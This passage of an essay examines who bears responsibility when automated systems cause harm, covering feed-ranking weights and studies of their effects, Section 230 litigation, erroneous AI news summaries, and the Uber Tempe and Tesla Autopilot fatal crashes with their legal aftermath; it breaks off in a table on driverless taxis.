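Suppose Leila opens her feed and the algorithm has three posts to rank: a local newspaper's report that her hospital may close, a friend's wedding photo, and a stranger's insult aimed at people who vote as she does. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a repost has a weight of 2, and scores are per hundred showings.

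| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital report | 6% | 3% | 0.5% | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| Wedding photo | 30% | 0% | 1% | 57 | 31 |
| Insult | 2% | 1% | 4% | 112 | 8 |

If a reply has a weight of 27, the insult comes first because Leila is fairly likely to reply to it. If a reply has a weight of 1, the wedding photo comes first and the insult comes last. The switch happens at a reply weight of about 9. The hospital report would come first if the company kept the reply weight at 1 and raised the repost weight from 2 to 20. The predictions about Leila are the same in all these cases.

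### What is left for an editor to choose

A newspaper editor who puts the hospital story on the front page has made a decision about that story and can defend it. At a platform, engineers and managers decide which reactions to predict and how much each one counts in the ranking. They usually test different versions on different groups of users and look for the one that keeps people coming back. Like the IRS officials who chose what audits should target, they set a policy without choosing its individual results. The weight they gave to replies helped put an insult above the hospital news in Leila's feed, but nobody chose that order for her.

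The newspaper's editor still decides whether to investigate the hospital and what goes in the report, but she no longer controls where it appears. She can try to regain some control by writing a headline that makes people argue, so the ranking weights may also influence what newspapers publish.

Companies can intervene more directly. Around the 2020 presidential election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed. According to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), they were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The changes were temporary, and some employees have claimed that Meta withdrew them for the sake of growth. A company that can do this has considerable control over what its users see, even if no employee chose any particular post. If it tells critics that "the algorithm" was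 responsible, it may be obscuring its own responsibility, a practice known as agency laundering.

### Whether ranking weakens readers' agency

People can only judge what they come across. If the hospital report is three hundredth in Leila's feed, she never considers whether it is important.

Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, examines this worry using three conditions for autonomy that he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous person can reason about how to reach her goals, has an adequate range of options, and is independent, meaning free from coercion and manipulation. Danaher doubts that recommendation software does much damage to people's ability to reason about how to reach their goals. He is more concerned that the options it offers may suit the company better than the user.

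Danaher sees two newer threats to independence. One is *hypernudging*, Karen Yeung's term for steering people with prompts that adapt to each person and mostly go unnoticed. The other is *micro-domination*, a term Tom O'Shea introduced to describe the lives of disabled people who depend on others for many small things. Each decision that others impose is too minor to take to court, but together these decisions have a major effect on a person's life. Danaher includes the choice of which news stories to read among the small decisions that people now hand to software, and Leila could hardly sue anyone over one missing story.

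An obvious reply is that editors have always done this. In a town with one newspaper, people talked about whatever the editor put on the front page, and they had fewer places to look for anything else. Danaher considers a general version of this reply, that the technology is an old threat in a new form, and accepts part of it. He observes that the Catholic Church once shaped Europeans' choices from birth to death, and that their choices today are more varied. He also accepts that filtering can help people choose, since most people would be stuck if they faced ten million films in random order.

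But he thinks two things may have changed. Software adjusts to a person faster than she can notice and resist. It also adjusts to each person separately, so people lose the sense of having a common problem. The second change seems especially important for news. If the editor buried the hospital story on page 17, everyone in town could see that and complain to him. Leila's neighbours can't see her feed, and Leila doesn't know what it left out.

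A different reply is that a company respects readers' choices when it follows their behaviour, and that if Leila sees insults, it is because she answers them. Danaher worries that software may cater to people's impulses instead of the preferences they would endorse on reflection. Researchers can test that by asking users what they want to see and comparing the answers with what their feeds show them.

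### What users want and what they react to

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

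The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets across all subjects, by 0.06, but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18.

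Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Given a deliberate choice, people may choose to hear less from those who disagree with them, so a feed that respects readers' agency won't necessarily expose them to a wider range of views.

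The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement. A larger selection might have included civil opponents whom people were glad to read. People may also give survey answers that make them look good. Still, the study is directly relevant to agency because it compares what the software showed people with what they said they wanted.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow on X reflect their values better than the posts its algorithm promotes. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American X users to rank basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed. The posts matched the users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal). But the posts that X was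 more likely to promote tended to express values the users ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15. This mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

Users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Their replies fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, probably because people reply to object. Replies were only 6.8% of the reactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but each can count heavily in the ranking. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it rests on 961 reactions from 149 people, and the researchers say it still needs an experimental test.

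If they are right, readers' own clicks only partly drive the result. Leila's replies bring her more insults, but she was telling a stranger that he was wrong, and the people who set the reply weight chose to treat that as a request for more.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

The largest experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), took place during the 2020 election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta and recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking.

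The second group spent much less time on the apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives the main differences on Facebook. People with the chronological feed saw almost half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what they saw, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in political polarisation, knowledge of politics or other key attitudes after three months.

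The differences in what people saw are more relevant to users' agency than the result on attitudes, because they show how much of a reader's choice of material depends on the ranking. People may have fewer ideas to consider even if they would have kept the same opinions anyway, so the result on attitudes doesn't show that their agency was intact.

Some of the criticism concerned Meta's involvement. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* says Meta could not censor the findings and could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

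A more specific criticism is that Meta introduced its 63 emergency changes during the experiment, so the ranked feed being tested was not the usual one. Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the study. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. A considerable part of that difference may therefore have come from temporary measures.

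The emergency changes probably don't account for all of the difference between the two feeds. Even if they caused the whole 24% fall, applying that figure to the measure Guess and colleagues used suggests that Facebook's normal ranking would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This calculation is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods they studied don't match exactly. The wider problem is that a company can change its ranking during a study without announcing it.

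*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X run without the company's help. *Science* published the work in November 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and had a language model score each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

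After three days without changes, the extension reranked the feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts down in the feeds of a randomly chosen group and left the other feeds unchanged. In the other experiment, it added hostile posts to some people's feeds.

Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their comparison group. People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect is about the size of the change in American attitudes over three years or slightly more. They also asked people about their emotions while they were reading the feed. Less hostility made people less angry and sad at the time, but the researchers found no effect on emotions after the experiment.

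About 74% of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, although they had installed the extension themselves. This matters for agency because people can't make allowances for an influence they don't notice. The same is true when a newspaper leaves out a story, and the influence here was small.

Moving hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. That makes it harder for a company to argue that it needs to show hostile posts to keep its users. But the study was too small to rule out modest drops in use, which might matter to a company that sells advertising.

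### Turning the ranking on, and then off

Another possible explanation for the absence of political effects in 2020 is that the ranking had already affected users' politics before the researchers switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so they could compare the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off.

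| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Each figure is the percentage-point difference from similar users who stayed on their original feed. None of the changes in the last column was statistically significant. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

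The ranked feed contained somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% against 14.6%) and far fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, so switching back would not have restored what they used to see.

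The asymmetry may have other causes. People who had sought out the chronological feed may differ from those who accepted the default, for example by wanting more control, and Gauthier and colleagues could adjust only for differences they had measured. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and they were measured on one platform under one owner.

The political shift shows only that opinions changed. Someone who reads an argument and comes to agree with it may be exercising her agency, and the experiment can't distinguish that from manipulation. The change in whom people followed is more troubling. Following an account is one of the most deliberate choices a user makes, which is why researchers use a chronological feed of followed accounts as a baseline for what people have chosen. If ranking influences that choice too, the company has partly shaped the baseline.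 Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study.

### Whose speech a feed is

American platforms have described their role in ranking differently in different court cases. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove posts or make them less visible. Industry groups challenged the laws, arguing that the First Amendment protects these decisions as the platforms' own expression.

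In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does. It left open the case of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is expressing anything if its software shows each person whatever it predicts they will like. A platform that defends itself by saying that users' clicks determine their feeds therefore weakens its claim that those feeds are its own speech.

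Platforms sued over harm usually rely on Section 230, part of a 1996 law. Under it, a website may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A website therefore generally isn't liable for a defamatory post, whereas a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints.

*Anderson v. TikTok* brought the two arguments together. Nylah Anderson died in 2021, at age ten, after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it to her. Her mother sued, and a trial court dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived the case.

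1. Section 230 protects a platform only from claims over information that someone else provided.
2. According to *Moody*, a platform's selection and arrangement of posts is its own expression.
3. TikTok's recommendation of the video to Nylah was such a selection.
4. So the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 did not protect it.

The court stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video and suggested that TikTok might have had immunity if she had. It did not decide whether TikTok was at fault.

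The argument is weakest in the step from 2 to 4. A platform's selection can be its own expression while the content it selects remains someone else's, as in an anthology of poems. Congress also passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 ruling that an online service could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. If every editorial decision made a platform the speaker, the law would protect little of what it was written to protect. Defenders of the TikTok ruling can answer that removing obscene messages from a board is very different from choosing a video for a particular ten-year-old. *Moody* also left open whether a feed that only follows users' behaviour is the platform's expression, and TikTok's may be partly that kind of feed.

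Other courts have disagreed with the Third Circuit. In February 2025, the Fourth Circuit ruled in *M.P. v. Meta* against the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, who claimed that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the killer. The court held that arranging and displaying other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 applied. In July 2025, a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims against platforms over the racist murder of ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority thought Section 230 protected the platforms if the ranked posts were other people's speech, and the First Amendment protected them if the ranking was their own speech.

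That would leave an accountability gap that has nothing to do with unpredictable machines. The company could have changed the ranking and may have known what it was doing, but no court would ask it to explain. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court could have decided whether Section 230 covers recommendations, but it resolved the case without doing so.

### The trials of 2026

Lawyers for young users have tried to avoid the question by suing over the apps' design instead of the posts, treating features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications as product defects. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that using their apps since childhood had harmed her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay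 $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child safety on its platforms.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had to testify in Los Angeles, so a forum with real powers could question the person with the most control over Meta's products. That rarely happened in the tax and benefits cases. But the verdicts did not resolve the disagreement over *Anderson*, because a claim about endless scrolling doesn't depend on which posts the company showed. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal, and immunity is likely to be one of the main issues. These cases don't help a reader whose feed hides the news about her hospital, because she has no injury that a jury could compensate.

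### A feed without profiling

European law offers readers a choice of feed rather than a lawsuit. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main factors in their ranking. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must also offer a version of each feed that is not based on *profiling*, which means using personal data to predict, for example, someone's interests or behaviour. This version can be chronological, but a list of the most popular posts in the country would also qualify.

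Meta offered a feed not based on profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when users closed them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court a few weeks before the Dutch general election. On 2 October 2025, a judge in Amsterdam ruled that this design unlawfully interfered with users' freedom to choose. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to find and keep it on once a user had selected it, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

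The ruling protected readers' agency in practice, because a choice of feed means little if a reader must make it again every time she opens the app. The X experiment suggests how much defaults matter, since three-quarters of its participants were using the default feed.

Under the duty, Leila can refuse profiling, but she can't ask for fewer insults or give replies less weight. If she switches to a chronological feed, the accounts that post most often will take up most of it, and she may see more from untrustworthy sources, as people did on Facebook in 2020. If the findings from X apply more widely, she will also keep seeing the accounts that the old ranking led her to follow, and she would need to review that list herself.

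### News summaries written by AI

Unlike ranking, AI summaries change the journalist's words. In 2024 Apple began using AI to condense iPhone notifications, including alerts from news apps. In December users received an alert under the BBC's name with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. Another summary, of *New York Times* alerts, stated that Israel's prime minister had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for him.

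The BBC had no control over the summaries, but readers had good reason to blame it for them. In that respect it was in a moral crumple zone, although it is an organisation and not a person. When the BBC complained, Apple first promised to make it clearer which alerts were summaries. This would have warned readers but not made the summaries more accurate. Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, after further false alerts. It later brought the summaries back as an option, with a warning that they might contain errors.

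Chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For this study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31% there were serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. ChatGPT, for example, still named Francis as pope after he had died.

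The broadcasters had an interest in the result because they compete with these products for readers. The researchers had also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 from free versions of systems that the companies have since replaced. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier study to 37% in this one. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often today's assistants make mistakes.

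The sourcing errors affect readers' agency even when the facts are right. A reader who knows that a claim comes from the health ministry can decide how far to trust it, but she loses that chance if the assistant attributes the claim to the wrong organisation or gives no source.

It may be easier to hold a company liable for a summary than for a ranking. Section 230 protects companies from liability for information that somebody else provided, and the BBC did not provide the sentence about Mangione. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the *Gonzalez* hearing that text written by AI might fall outside the protection for this reason. But most wrong summaries don't defame or injure anyone in a way that would justify a lawsuit. A broadcaster can correct its own mistake in front of roughly the same audience, but it has no way of knowing who read a mistake that a chatbot made in its name.

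## Cars that drive while a human supervises

Unlike a reader, who can't see what a feed has left out, a person supervising a self-steering car can see the road and brake to prevent a crash, so she seems to meet both the knowledge condition and the control condition. But her job is to watch the car drive well for hours and still notice, within a few seconds, when it is about to kill someone.

### Who has to watch the road

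Engineers sort automated cars into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is the important one for questions of responsibility. A Level 2 car, such as one running Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and adjust its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout and deal with any hazard. At Level 3 and above, the system monitors the road while it is on, although a Level 3 car may still require the person inside to take over. A Level 4 car can drive without human help within set limits. Driverless taxis work this way, for example within a mapped part of a city.

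Test cars don't fit this scheme neatly. Uber was aiming for Level 4 on routes it had mapped, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. While the system was unfinished, an employee had to supervise it as closely as a Level 2 driver must, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

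### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. One of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 44 mph with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done.

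| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Nothing |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Nothing |
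| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Could no longer steer around her, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and she braked afterwards.

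The software predicted where an object was going partly from where it had been, but it discarded that history whenever the object's classification changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg from a "vehicle" to an "unknown object", it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but Herzberg was walking across it.

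Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. Yet it trained operators to look out for such people, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second at that point, so that a false alarm would not make the car brake hard unnecessarily. This concern was reasonable, because sudden braking can also cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking. The car did not warn Vasquez when the one-second delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely,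 and by then it was too late to prevent it.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But when a British research centre tested a real car with a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's braking on.

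### What Uber knew about its operators

The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at spotting a machine's failures when failures are rare, and calls the result *automation complacency*. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. She had stopped checking rather than accepted a wrong answer from the software, so her case differs from the related problem of automation bias.

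Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers caught 18 operators breaking the ban on using phones and dismissed nine of them. Every car had cameras, but the managers seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

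About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars. This person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made the recording simpler, and with one operator per car Uber could run more cars. But the second employee had also watched the road, and their presence would have made it awkward for the operator to watch television. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management.

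Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". This is a good reply to Matthias's argument that people are not responsible for what they cannot foresee. Managers at Uber knew that the software was unfinished, that people crossed the road where they shouldn't, and that some operators looked at their phones. They could therefore have foreseen that someone might die, even though nobody at Uber could have known that the software would mistake Herzberg for a vehicle and then a bicycle. The company could have put the second operator back at any time.

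### One guilty plea

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board does not assign legal fault, so its findings did not settle who should be held responsible for the death.

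ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe* reports that the local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had a potential conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber. The office asked the prosecutor of Yavapai County to decide whether to charge the company. In March 2019 she found no basis for criminal charges. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, noted that her office did not explain its reasons, so we don't know whether she thought Uber had committed no crime or only that nobody could prove one. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019), and had closed its testing programme in Arizona.

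Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee.

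The two sides also disagreed about what Vasquez had been looking at. The authorities said she was streaming a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging app for Uber's employees on her work phone. If her lawyers were right, part of the distraction came from her employer. But Vasquez had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, and the tablet's records contradict this. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

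### Was she a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term by comparison with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and, often, the company behind it. A summary of Elish's work published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, adds that this can happen accidentally or intentionally. Memex's *This morning’s Observer column* puts the operator in Tempe in this position, along with the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

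Elish's definition requires that the person had limited control and that others hold her responsible for more than she deserves. The first condition fits Vasquez badly, because she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting, which would probably have been enough. Uber was paying Vasquez to be attentive, but she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

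Uber was careless to make safety depend on something that people are known to do badly, but its carelessness does not excuse Vasquez. The NTSB's account of how badly people supervise self-driving cars is therefore compatible with its conclusion that Vasquez caused the crash, although Visual Expert, a website that analyses the crash, argues that the two contradict each other.

The argument from human limits would be much stronger if Vasquez had been facing the road and her mind had wandered, because nobody can simply decide to stay alert for hours. But leaving a phone switched off takes no unusual concentration. The camera showed her taking a phone out of her bag and putting it in the centre console about 15 minutes before the drive began. If she then used it to watch television, we can trace her inattention in the last six seconds to a free choice, much as we trace a drunk driver's crash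 to his drinking.

The second part of the definition fits better. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and Volvo's evidence suggests that the braking system Uber had switched off would probably have done so too. Uber paid a settlement and lost its right to test in Arizona, but no court examined its decisions in public. Vasquez was convicted of a crime. She deserved some of the blame, but the crumple zone idea still applies because no one else had to answer for the death in a criminal court.

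### A jury that divided the fault

In a civil case, a jury can hold both a driver and a company responsible for the same death. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he had not been watching the road and said he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles.

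McGee's inattention resembled Vasquez's, but he was a customer, not a trained employee. Uber had given Vasquez at least three weeks of training, which covered the limits of its software. McGee's idea of what his car could do depended much more on what Tesla had told its customers. In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB observed that names such as Autopilot can add to public confusion about how much a car can do by itself. After a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, the board had also asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to find better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers.

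Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million and added punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate.

| Part of the award | Calculation | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 33% of $129 million | about $43 million |
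| Punitive damages | Against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total | $43 million + $200 million | about $243 million |

McGee's share of the compensation would be about $86 million, but he had settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant at the trial.

When jurors divide fault by percentage, the shares must add up to 100, so assigning more to the driver means assigning less to the company. This is sensible for compensation, because the victims' losses are fixed and nobody should pay for the same loss twice, but it is a poor way to measure blame. Suppose Tesla had sold the same car with the same promises, but McGee had only glanced at the radio. A jury would probably have given him a smaller share and Tesla a larger one, even though Tesla would have behaved no differently.

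Punitive damages are not limited in this way, because they concern only the conduct of the party that pays them. The jury found McGee twice as much at fault as Tesla but still decided that Tesla deserved to be punished.

### The appeal

The trial judge let the award stand, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July 2026 to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They say this is the maximum under Florida law.

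If that limit is three times Tesla's own share, it is about $128 million, which would reduce the total to roughly $170 million. If it is instead three times the victims' full losses, the limit is $387 million, and the $200 million is well within it.

The larger dispute is whether a driver's recklessness excuses the carmaker. A manufacturers' trade association argued that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

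In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to cancel the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Evidence that he was reckless cannot be enough, since the jury had already assigned him two-thirds of the fault. Tesla has to show that the jury had no proper basis for finding that the company also contributed. If a supervised system predictably encourages people to stop supervising, a driver's inattention may be part of the case against the carmaker.

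The appeal also concerns how such verdicts affect later cars. The three attorneys general say that excessive punitive damages discourage useful inventions. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Uber's history partly supports the lawyers, because the company fixed the radar conflict and began monitoring its operators' eyes in real time only after someone had died. But it made these changes without a verdict against it, so bad publicity and the loss of its testing rights may have been enough.

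### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked members of the public to assign blame for invented crashes in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The primary driver controls the car, and the secondary driver can step in. Either can be a human or a machine.

In some of the stories only one driver makes a mistake, such as when the primary driver is steering safely and the secondary driver takes over and swerves into the pedestrian. In others both drivers make mistakes: the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to step in. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

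The Tempe and Florida crashes are both of the second kind. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that any standards juries set for these cars may be too low. They suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead.

In a later study, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues found that participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. This suggests that not realising how hard it is to supervise a machine doesn't fully explain why people blame the driver. Explaining complacency to jurors may therefore not change their verdicts much.

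In *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du compared equivalent crashes caused by either the human or the automation. Participants judged the crash more harshly when the automation had caused it, and gave more blame to the automation and its creators. A carmaker therefore has a good reason to look for a human mistake after a crash, because a careless driver seems to change how people see the machine's part in it.

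The Miami jury's percentages fit the pattern that Awad and colleagues found, but its punitive award does not look like a weak reaction. One verdict can't confirm or refute an experiment, and the jurors had much more information than a short story provides, including evidence about how Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot. The criminal case against Vasquez, by contrast, was about her own conduct.

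## Cars with no driver

When a driverless taxi hits someone, there is no driver inside to blame. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American driverless taxi service. In October 2023, a car run by its then rival Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of the accident. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding its taxis in December 2024.

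### Who can affect a manoeuvre

| | Usual role | Power over a manoeuvre as it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Chooses the destination | Can ask the car to pull over, but can't steer or brake |
| Remote staff | Help a car that is stuck or has crashed | Some, if they connect in time |
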